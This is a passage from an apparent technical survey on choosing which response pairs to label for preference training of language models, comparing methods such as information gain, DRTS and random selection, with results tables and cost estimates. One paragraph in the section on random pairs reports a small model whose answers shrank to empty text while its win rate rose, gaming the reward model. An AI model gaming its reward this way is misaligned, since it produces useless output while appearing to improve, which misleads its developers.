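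Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity between two responses' embeddings, $\mathrm{rep}(y)$ is a candidate's representativeness, measured as its average similarity to the rest of the pool, and $\lambda$ is the weight on variety. Representativeness is a proxy for quality because, in tasks such as translation, an output that resembles many other samples is usually good.

In a collapsed pool, the two aims conflict. Suppose the pool contains two kinds of answer, the more common kind has a share $s$, and answers of the same kind are practically identical. The formula selects one of each kind only if $\lambda$ exceeds $2s - 1$. At a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the more common kind must make up less than 75% of the pool. If it makes up 98%, $\lambda$ must be above 0.96. But a high $\lambda$ favors the least similar candidate, which may be gibberish. In the four-candidate pool, A and A' have a similarity of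 0.98, each has a similarity of 0.6 to B, and C has a similarity of 0.1 to all the others. The rule selects A and A' when $\lambda$ is below 0.25, B with either A or A' when it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and a pair that includes C when it is above 0.5.

Jinnai and Honda tested AEPO on pools of up to 128 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with one reward model as the annotator and another as the judge. After DPO on random pairs, the model beat its starting version in 57% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the sampling settings. AEPO raised this to 60.3% with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 or 1. With $\lambda$ at zero, AEPO selects the two most typical responses, and the win rate was 55.3%, worse than with random pairs. A second judge gave the same order but smaller differences. This is fairly direct evidence that choosing typical, and therefore similar, candidates wastes labels, although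 no people labeled or judged the responses.

The advantage also depends on the task. On prompts about helpfulness, labelling eight responses each for a quarter as many prompts worked well. When Jinnai and Honda labelled all 128 responses to every AlpacaFarm prompt, which took 64 times as many annotations, the win rate reached 67.3%. Choosing two good candidates therefore recovers only part of the benefit of labelling them all.

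### From robots to language models

Researchers developed many of these rules for robots, where a person compares two movements instead of two texts. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues chose comparisons by volume removal, which aims to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible with each answer. For two options, this amounts to maximising $1 - \bar p^2 - (1-\bar p)^2$. Like entropy, this quantity depends only on the average prediction $\bar p$ and peaks when $\bar p$ is 50%.

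Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical movements is an optimal query under volume removal, even though the answer reveals nothing. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. They argue that the rule had worked in practice because the search program usually got stuck on some other pair before it found the useless optimum, so a better search would have made the robot learn more slowly.

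A user study then compared volume removal with information gain on 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule produced them. People found the information-gain questions easier in every setting. In the two simulations, they also said less often that they could not tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

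*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied ensemble disagreement to larger neural networks. People compared video clips of one or two seconds, and the researchers sent them the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. The researchers called this a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, but left that for later work.

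Searching for one ideal comparison at a time also takes a lot of computing time, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) selects several at once. The search is easier with language models because the collector picks from a finite pool of candidates.

### A guarantee on the number of labels

None of these rules comes with a proof that it uses close to the fewest possible labels to find every winner. Zhao and Jun provide one, under the assumption that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. Their argument for labelling near-ties leads to an explicit design. If $q$ is the share of labels that each pair receives and $\mathcal{I}_q$ is the average information per label, the best shares achieve

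$$\rho^* = \min_q \max_d \frac{d^\top \mathcal{I}_q^{-1} d}{(\theta^\top d)^2},$$

where $d$ runs over the feature differences of all pairs in the set. The numerator measures the error in a pair's estimated gap and the denominator is the square of the true gap. The design makes the worst ratio as small as possible, so that no pair's error is large enough to hide its winner.

If a feature difference shrinks to a tenth of its size, the ratio stays the same because its numerator and denominator both shrink a hundredfold. Labels on larger differences can therefore determine the order of near-duplicates.

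Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in their label count grows with $\rho^*$, and that no method that reliably finds every winner can use far fewer labels. This guarantee weakens as the gaps widen. Ignoring fixed constants and logarithms, the main term can be about 1.2 times the lower bound if the largest gap is 2, but about 19 times if it is 5. The method also needs extra labels for a warm-up phase, and the collector has to label all the selected pairs again at the end, because the statistical bound does not hold for labels on pairs chosen in response to earlier labels. The theory excludes exact ties because they have no winner.

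They also offer a simpler rule, without a general guarantee, that labels the pair with the largest value of

$$w(d) - |\hat\theta^\top d|,$$

where $w$ is the half-width of the confidence interval for the gap and $\hat\theta$ contains the estimated weights. This is the distance by which the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. It is negative once the winner is clear. If the standard deviation of the gap across the three reward models stands in for $w$, the rule picks A and B from the worked pool, at 1.22, while A and A' get −0.1.

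Zhao and Jun illustrate the benefit with $n$ independent features, each with its own pair, where every weight is 1 except for one small weight $\epsilon$. A standard design that reduces uncertainty everywhere needs labels in proportion to $n/\epsilon^2$. Their rule needs about $n + 1/\epsilon^2$ because it stops labelling the easy pairs. With 100 features and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the standard design needs 10,000 labels and their rule needs 200, before constants and logarithms. The example favours their method because labels on one pair provide no information about the others.

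### Keeping track of many possible reward models

Information gain and variance both require a set of plausible reward models, and training many takes a lot of computation. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) replace the separately trained models with a Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. In their method, PreferenceEKF, the hidden quantity is the reward model's weights and each label is a measurement. Tracking the uncertainty of every weight would take too much memory, so the filter works in about 200 directions found during a short warm-up. They can then sample 100 reward models from the filter's estimate with little computation.

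The update after each label contains the same two factors as the Fisher information, so a near-duplicate pair hardly moves the estimate.

In 12 simulated control tasks with 60 labels each, PreferenceEKF ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five models and fitted held-out preferences better. Choosing pairs by information gain rather than at random helped the ensemble a great deal, but the advantage for PreferenceEKF was small and not statistically significant ($p = 0.077$). Choosing by entropy or disagreement did not help PreferenceEKF. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of people, active choice did not beat random choice for any of the five methods they tried. They suspect the labelers wanted different things, which a single reward function cannot represent. The networks were also tiny compared with language models, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method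 would scale.

### When the reward models are wrong about their own uncertainty

Choosing pairs by how much an ensemble's members disagree helps only if that disagreement tracks their errors. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) trained an ensemble whose members started from the same language model and differed in the initialisation of their last layer. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated: outcomes given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. But the members' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors, and choosing pairs by it was no better than choosing at random. The suggested reason is that the members were too similar, so they made the same mistakes.

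*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives a more encouraging result, from five models trained on separate sets of prompts and tested on 37,614 new comparisons. The models' average prediction matched the reference label 92.0% of the time where they disagreed least, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed most. Still, given one wrong prediction and one right one, the models disagreed more on the wrong one only 67% of the time. The tenth with the most disagreement contained about a sixth of all the errors, so labelling only those pairs would miss the rest.

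Errors that all the models share are the most serious for a collector. Suppose C is an excellent answer in an unusual format, and all three reward models have learnt to give that format low scores. The variance is zero and the predicted outcome is nearly certain, so neither the variance rule nor information gain would ever select C against A'. The largest-gap rule would select that pair, and the surprising label would expose the mistake. Random choice would also expose it eventually, which is a good reason to label some random pairs even when a more sophisticated rule selects the others.

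The variance rule can also request labels that are of little use. Reward models may give erratic scores to text unlike anything in their training data, and the rule will then send that text to a person. The label would reduce the models' disagreement, but the policy might never produce such a response again.

### Differences the pool does not contain

A rule can't select a contrasting pair if the pool doesn't contain one. If the pool holds only A and A', every rule selects that pair, and the label is no more useful than before. If a collector samples sixteen candidates for each of 1,000 prompts from the collapsed policy, which gives one answer 98% of the time, and labels one pair per prompt, about 720 of the labels will compare rewordings of the same answer under any rule.

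The size of the pool matters for the same reason. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) collected 100 comparisons of maze routes from each of six people and trained on 15 of them. Choosing comparisons at random worked slightly better than choosing by ensemble disagreement when the pool was one person's 100 comparisons, but slightly worse when it was all 600. The researchers' explanation is that a good rule has more to find in a larger pool, though the differences were small and only six people took part.

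A collector can skip a prompt when none of its candidate pairs is worth labelling. Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost of asking each question from its information gain, and prove that the process should stop once every question's cost exceeds its information gain. A collector who applied this test to one prompt at a time would skip a pool of near-copies and save the label for another prompt, but would also skip a pool whose differences the reward models have not yet learnt to score. Melikidze and colleagues label a pair for every prompt, and leave the choice of prompts to future work.

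## How many labels the choice of pairs saves

Estimates of the saving range from about 90% of the labels to none. Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a result that took 200,000 with ordinary training. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found that a rule for choosing pairs did no better than choosing them at random and took about twenty times as long. Melikidze and colleagues tested nine methods on the same prompts, and some did much better than random choice while others did worse. All three studies used models in place of human labellers, so they measure how quickly one model learns another model's preferences.

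### A tenfold saving from two changes

Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It drew each label at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. They evaluated the trained model by how often the simulated annotator would prefer its answers to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

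They compared four procedures.

| Procedure | Source of the candidates | Pair that gets the label |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model throughout | Random |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | A policy updated after every 64 labels | Random two of sixteen |
| Information-directed | A policy updated after every 64 labels | The two of sixteen whose predicted outcome varies most across 100 reward models |

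Choosing the pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, which is the difference between online training with chosen pairs and offline training. The rest comes from frequent updates. Online training with random pairs already did much better than offline training on the same number of labels, and choosing the pairs improved it further.

The last two procedures can be compared fairly directly because both sampled sixteen candidates per prompt and updated the policy in nearly the same way. The extra reward models added less than 5% to the number of parameters.

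The online procedures also depended on a correction unrelated to pairs. Online training tends to improve a policy for a while and then ruin it. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the signal that reinforces each response. A developer who copied only the rule for choosing pairs might not save as many labels.

They also project a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but this is an extrapolation. They fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

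$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for the offline and information-directed procedures. If the exponents are $b_1$ for the information-directed procedure and $b_2$ for the offline one, the saving grows in proportion to $n^{\,b_1/b_2 - 1}$. For it to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b_1$ must be about 2.2 times $b_2$, and both curves must keep their shape. The offline curve would have to hold up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts. The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%.

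An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers better isolates the effect of choosing pairs. In 2024 Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 candidates for each test prompt. Double Thompson sampling, which pairs two candidates that might each be the best, needed about 3,000 labels to match the performance of random pairs with 30,000. Because the language model was fixed, better candidates in later rounds can't explain the reduction.

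In the same experiment, infomax, the variance rule, did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The 2026 study nevertheless used infomax. A possible reason is that infomax can use labels on answers already known to be poor, and a policy that keeps improving produces fewer such answers. Neither study tested this.

### Nine methods on the same prompts

Melikidze and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback and used a pool of 30 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. A Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters graded answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average was labelled the preferred one. From each set of labelled pairs they trained a policy by DPO and, separately, a reward model, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model.

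They tested the policies on grade-school mathematics, following precise instructions, resistance to common misconceptions and AlpacaEval 2, and averaged the four scores. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model can pick out good answers in areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety. The starting model averaged 0.506 on the four policy tests and scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The table shows the gains, along with the judge's average grades for the winning and losing answers.

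| Method | Winner's grade | Loser's grade | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best of four against a random one of the rest | 4.75 | 3.81 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
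| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

DeltaQwen needs no labels because it always marks the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then pairs it with the rival it is least certain to beat. Pairing the best answer with the worst requires grades for all 30 answers, while DRTS and DeltaUCB find pairs almost as far apart in quality with grades for only two.

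Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, using at most a sixth as many labels. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match reward models trained on a full dataset collected without active selection.

The policy gains depend heavily on AlpacaEval 2, where scores moved far more than on the other tests. Without it, the advantage of DRTS over random pairs falls from 0.081 to 0.047. With all four tests included, DRTS also beat random pairs by 0.047 to 0.068 on three other collections of prompts.

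The reward model gains are less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the policy gains averaged +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB. The reward model gains averaged +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as the +0.278 for random pairs. DeltaUCB's drop from +0.339 is about five times the standard deviation between seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The researchers tuned the selection rules separately for policies and reward models, and the repeated runs may have used settings that suited only the policies. For reward models on the other three collections, DRTS ranged from 0.012 worse than random pairs to 0.040 better.

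### Why two strong answers taught less than two random ones

Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers, as intended, but the winners' average grade was only 0.27 points above the losers', compared with 0.96 for random pairs and 2.78 for DRTS. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that finding the best answer and finding an informative pair are different goals, and that pairs with large grade gaps give a less noisy signal.

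Random noise in the labels can't be the reason here. The judge ran at temperature zero and the answer with the higher average grade always won, so grading the same pair again would normally give the same label. The judge could still make systematic errors, and a small one is more likely to decide the winner when two answers are a quarter of a point apart.

Another possible reason, suggested by a test with smaller pools, is that the pairs contained too few bad answers. Melikidze and colleagues ran DRTS, which looks for wide gaps, on four pools.

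| Models in the pool | Policy gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

When answers came from only the 15 largest models, a rule for choosing pairs that had worked well did worse than random pairs from all 30 models. A pool of strong answers contains little contrast for any rule to select. For example, if every answer gets the arithmetic right, no label can train the policy to avoid wrong arithmetic.

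The result also depends on training with DPO. With IPO, the method that uses the probability of winning directly, double Thompson sampling gained 0.128, compared with 0.123 for random pairs. Its gain on AlpacaEval 2, 0.480, was the highest of the nine methods, though the policy got worse at following precise instructions. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and adjusts for length, double Thompson sampling again did worse than random pairs, gaining 0.103 compared with 0.166. The labels on strong answers therefore contained useful information that DPO mostly didn't use.

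Random pairs did much better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO. DRTS led by only 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, although it used fewer labels. Replacing DPO with SimPO while keeping random pairs raised the gain from +0.046 to +0.166, a bigger improvement than replacing random pairs with DRTS under DPO.

Double Thompson sampling did well in 2024 on a different kind of test, in which the reward model had to find the best of 100 answers from one model. That required ranking the top candidates accurately. Labels on pairs of strong answers are well suited to this, but they don't train a reward model to recognise the mistakes that RewardBench 2 tests for.

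### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

DRTS and DeltaUCB build on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can improve by learning from the difference in quality between two answers, even if it could already write a better answer than either. If so, a collector should worry less about finding an excellent answer and more about making sure that the preferred answer is clearly better than the other.

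The simplest experiment measures an answer's quality by its number of bold headings. A small Llama model used 5.9 headings on average before training, and none of the main training answers had more than three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
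| DPO, 3 headings in both answers | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards the three headings in its training examples. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two answers and went far past both, to 81 headings, with almost every word a heading. When both answers had three headings, the number barely changed, as expected when candidates are alike in the trait that matters. The DPO result also shows that a clear, consistent contrast can teach a preference much more strongly than intended.

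Geng and colleagues found smaller effects for general quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2 and training the model to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. In a larger test, they trained Tulu's 8-billion-parameter fine-tuned model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model matched the finished Tulu 3 without using any grades, whereas Tulu 3's developers had spent about $10,000 on grades from GPT-4o.

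They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. If one teacher is better than another, the difference between their labels points in the right direction even when both give misleading labels. With high probability, a student that is already better than both teachers can improve by following that difference. In their experiments with language models, the winner had to be at least roughly as good as the model in training. Above that level, the size of the quality gap between winner and loser mattered most.

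This may help explain infomax's poor results in the test of nine methods. It chose many answers from small, erratic models because the reward models' scores for those answers were the most uncertain. The winning answers had an average grade of 3.67, the lowest of any method, and were only about half a point better than the losing ones. When Melikidze and colleagues trained a policy on these pairs with IPO, its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 0.758 to almost zero.

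DeltaQwen applies the hypothesis without any labels and gave the largest policy gain under DPO. So for general ability, a collector might need no labels if they pair a large model's responses with a small model's. But these pairs teach only how larger models differ from smaller ones. Since no reader judges the pairs, they can't show whether readers prefer a rhyming goldfish poem to an inventive one.

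DeltaQwen also gave by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to its lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models. A reward model could also predict every label from the larger model's style alone. With IPO and SimPO, policies trained on DeltaQwen's pairs did worse than those trained on random pairs.

### The widest gap is not the best one

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether pairing the best candidate with the worst, which gives the most contrast, is ideal. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they kept seven answers: those with the highest and lowest scores, the one nearest the mean score, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers make 21 possible pairs, so they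 trained 21 policies from each model by DPO.

In most cases, the best pair, judged by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, was an answer scoring two standard deviations above the mean and one scoring two below. The rows below show the pattern in a follow-up with 400 answers per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct. In every row, the winner is the highest-scoring answer.

| Losing answer | Win rate |
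|---|---|
| The lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| 1 below the mean | 48.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| 1 above the mean | 42.3% |
| 2 above the mean | 28.4% |

Pairing the best answer with another very good one gave by far the worst result, but choosing the widest gap also lowered the result by seven points. Between these two choices, the result hardly changed over a range of two standard deviations. Always pairing the best and worst candidates eventually did worse as the number of samples grew. The win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

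Xiao and colleagues think the policy overfits to extreme pairs, because those pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They support this by arguing that if scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap between the best and worst of $n$ answers is approximately $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and the logistic loss flattens out as the gap grows. But that gap is in the reward model's scores, while the DPO loss depends on the policy's own scores, which start out equal. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 answers is often defective, such as a garbled text, and the policy can learn to avoid such answers without learning much about quality. That would also make the loss fall quickly.

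In practice, they advise taking the best of all the samples as the winner and the worst of five random samples as the loser. They describe this loser as an approximation of the answer that scores two standard deviations below the mean. For normally distributed scores, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but judging by the table, it works nearly as well. With this method, results generally improved as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200.

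This experiment used a reward model instead of human labels to score every answer, but people collecting labels can use its result as a guide. A rule for choosing pairs needs to avoid the most extreme failures and near-ties between good answers, but it doesn't need to find pairs with an exact score gap.

### Where random pairs did as well or better

Oh and colleagues ran DPO online, sampling new candidates from the policy as it trained. They used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labels came from several reward models and three versions of GPT-5, in different runs. They gave random choice and the active rule the same number of labels and ran each combination with three seeds.

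The active rule first kept the prompts on which the policy's answers had the highest entropy. Then, from those, it took the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that DPO computes from the policy and the reference model.

Across the 27 combinations of model, labeller and task, random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 and pairs chosen by the active rule in 10, though many of the differences were small. When a version of GPT-5 supplied the labels, random pairs did better in all six comparisons. The largest of these six differences was for a small Qwen model on harmlessness, where the win rate was 85% with random pairs and 66% with chosen pairs.

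A model's win rate could rise even as its answers got worse. In one run, the average length of Gemma 2B's answers fell from 206 characters to zero while its win rate rose above 70%. An empty answer is harmless, and the reward model apparently gave it a high score. To detect such failures, Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

The active rule seemed to limit the loss of accuracy. On harmlessness, Gemma 2B lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy with one reward model and 12.4 with another when it trained on random pairs. With chosen pairs, the changes were +0.1 and −0.4. Oh and colleagues suggest that active choice may stabilise fragile models even if it does not improve their win rates.

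The evidence for this comes from very few runs. The standard deviations for random pairs were 15.9 and 14.1 points across three seeds, about what you would get if a single run in each set had lost nearly 30 points. On the general instructions, with a stronger reward model as labeller, Gemma 2B lost over 9 points on average with either method. A Llama model on the same prompts, with a weaker reward model, lost 9.4 points with the active rule and gained 1.1 with random pairs. The active rule may prevent some collapses, but it didn't do so reliably.

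### Which explanations fit

Oh and colleagues suspect that random pairs did well because the policy's candidates already differed enough. To see why this could matter, suppose a policy gives two kinds of answer, a collector samples sixteen candidates per prompt, and only a pair with one answer of each kind is worth labelling. A perfect rule for choosing pairs finds such a pair whenever the sixteen candidates include both kinds.

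| Share of the rarer answer | Random pair is useful | Perfect rule finds a useful pair | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Almost 100% | 2.0 times |
| 20% | 32% | 97% | 3.0 times |
| 10% | 18% | 81% | 4.5 times |
| 2% | 4% | 28% | 7.0 times |

When the candidates are varied, a perfect rule for choosing pairs can at most double the number of useful labels. The gain grows as the candidates become more alike, up to eightfold with sixteen candidates, but more prompts then have no useful pair. Choosing pairs therefore helps most when most candidates are alike but some still differ.

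The explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments settles it. Asghari and colleagues also drew each pool from a single policy, yet choosing pairs helped. Neither group reports how varied its pools were. The strongest evidence that the pool matters is the drop from +0.112 to +0.017 when Melikidze and colleagues removed the smaller models.

A difference in what learns from the labels explains more. In the information-directed procedure of Asghari and colleagues, the labelled pair trained a reward model, which then scored all sixteen candidates. The policy learned from the labelled pair and from pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates, which needed no labels of their own. The procedure could therefore use labels for uncertain comparisons and still train the policy on candidates with widely different scores.

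In DPO with fixed labels, each labelled pair has to be both informative about the reward and useful for training the policy. A pair that would settle a disagreement between reward models may have too small a gap between its responses to train a policy well, while a pair with a wide gap may do little to improve a reward model. Infomax's results in the table of nine methods fit this. It had the fourth-highest gain for reward models, though its lead over random pairs was within the noise, but it tied for the lowest gain for policies. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without a reward model, but could not make that competitive.

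Results from one rule for choosing pairs are a poor guide to how another will perform. In the test of nine methods, the five rules that used uncertainty produced policy gains from +0.016 to +0.127, and random choice fell within that range. Even the two rules called infomax differ, and the version that Melikidze and colleagues tested can favour near-duplicates.

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested favors pairs with a large gap in implicit reward, not pairs on which reward models disagree. A large gap means that the policy is already confident about which answer should win. In DPO, the size of the update is proportional to one minus the probability that the policy gives to the winner. If the gap is 3, that factor is 0.05 when the label agrees with the policy and 0.95 when it disagrees. The rule therefore helps when the policy is confidently wrong, and otherwise selects pairs whose labels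 change little. At the start of training every gap is zero, so the second step can't distinguish between pairs. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule, and their result is not evidence against choosing by variance.

Model size is unlikely to explain why the results differ, since the trained models had 9 billion parameters in the first study, 8 billion in the second and up to 7 billion in the third. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models may benefit even less from active choice of pairs, because they already know more before this stage of training. Their 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with chosen pairs than with random ones, but all the models in these studies are much smaller than leading models.

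**Noise in the labels.** A good rule might save more when labels are noisy, because each label is less informative, but large savings don't require noise. Melikidze and colleagues found a large saving for policies with a judge that has no random noise. The results from simulated annotators fit the idea that noise increases savings only loosely. The 2024 experiment and the study by Asghari and colleagues both drew labels at random, and both found large savings. In the 2024 experiment, asking for the same label twice gave the same answer only about 62% of the time, as one would expect if the better response typically won about three times in four.

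The saving could be larger or smaller with human labels. In the two studies with random labels, the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the reward models assumed. People are less consistent, and choosing pairs actively did not beat choosing them at random when Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd. A tenfold saving with a simulated annotator is a good reason to run a trial with people, but it is not reliable enough to use in a budget.

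### What choosing pairs costs

Oh and colleagues found that each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random pairs. The active rule takes longer because it generates and scores extra candidates. Twenty times the computing time is hard to justify when another model provides the labels almost for free, especially if the chosen pairs are no better than random ones.

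With human labels, the same overhead could be trivial. If a suitable processor costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents per batch, probably less than a person would charge to compare a few long answers carefully. Labeling would be the main expense, so an effective rule wouldn't have to save many labels to cover its own cost.

Melikidze and colleagues report that generating all 30 answers for every UltraFeedback prompt took about 600 hours of processor time, grading them took another 600, and choosing the pairs took only 32. A collector who wants random pairs can pick two models in advance for each prompt, and so needs only a fifteenth of the answers and grades. If processor time scales evenly, random pairs would take about 80 hours, compared with about 1,232 for chosen pairs.

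| | Random pairs, all prompts | DRTS, a sixth of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 40 hours | 100 hours |
| Choosing pairs | 0 | 5 hours |
| Grading two answers per prompt | 40 hours | 7 hours |
| Total processor time | 80 hours | 112 hours |
| Labelled pairs | 60,000 | 10,000 |

Choosing pairs would use about 40% more processor time when a model does the grading. If people did the labelling, choosing pairs would take about 65 extra hours of processor time and save 50,000 human labels. The smaller pool of five large and five small models would reduce the computation needed to generate answers, with some loss in quality.

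These estimates don't count the labels used to train the model that the selection rule relies on. Melikidze and colleagues built their ensemble on a reward model that other developers had trained on preference data, so it could distinguish many good answers from bad ones before any new labels were collected. A collector working in a specialised field, or in a language with few existing labels, may have no such model. The first several thousand labels would then be needed to train one, and the saving would start later.

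## Recognising close pairs from their labels, and handling them

The labels on a batch can show that its pairs were too close. Labellers often disagree on such pairs, change their choices when the two responses swap places, and give many "slightly better" ratings, and a reward model predicts their choices barely better than chance. Each of these signs can also have another cause, so a collector should look for several.

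### What happened as Llama 2 improved

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for an open chat model. An annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses, picked one and graded how much better it was. To make the responses differ, Meta used two variants of the model and varied the temperature. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, then tested how often each predicted the annotator's choice on held-out pairs.

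| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The bottom row implies that clear preferences were a minority. With an overall accuracy of 63.2%, at most a third of the helpfulness pairs can have had the highest grade, and the share would be that high only if all the other pairs had the lowest grade.

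Over 14 weekly batches, the share of negligible preferences rose sharply and the share of strong ones fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the model's improvement, which left annotators choosing between two equally good responses. But new annotators also joined, and Meta deliberately made the prompts harder and the conversations longer. The batches grew as well, so 55% of all comparisons came from the last four weeks, when clear preferences had become rarer.

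A reward model may miss differences that people can see, so accuracy near 50% does not prove that pairs are close. One part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, pairs good responses with great ones. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) notes that a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored below 55% on this part after training on either of two popular datasets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. Both models were tested on the same pairs, so the low scores came from the smaller model or its training data.

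### Why 54.8% does not measure reliability

A result from October 2026 is easy to misread in the same way. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset unrelated to the training method of that name, in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the researchers used those ratings to estimate how much people valued twelve features of the text, such as its length and its relevance to the prompt. In later turns, people rated two samples from the same model. The estimates correctly predicted which sample a person preferred in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs.

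The 54.8% accuracy measures how well twelve features, with the same weights for everyone, predict a choice. It does not mean that people chose almost at random, because nobody judged the same pair twice. Someone who always picked the factually correct answer would be perfectly reliable, but none of the twelve features measures factual accuracy. If each person picks a given response with some fixed probability, people could repeat their choices anywhere from just over 50% of the time to 100%, and the prediction accuracy could still be 54.8%.

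Chen and colleagues also report an accuracy of 65.8% on pairs from opening turns. The predictor's input also included which AI had written each answer, so the 11-point difference does not show how much harder it is to choose between two samples from the same AI.

### Slight preferences and the order of the responses

For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people usually compared each pair and graded one response as slightly to much better than the other. They could not declare a tie. They also rated each response's helpfulness separately. When the two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the combined comparisons still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time.

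Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons can pick up differences that separate ratings miss. That is plausible, but they also told annotators to prefer the shorter response when two were otherwise tied, so some of the consistent choices may come from this rule. A reward model would then learn to prefer short answers from pairs in which people had no real preference.

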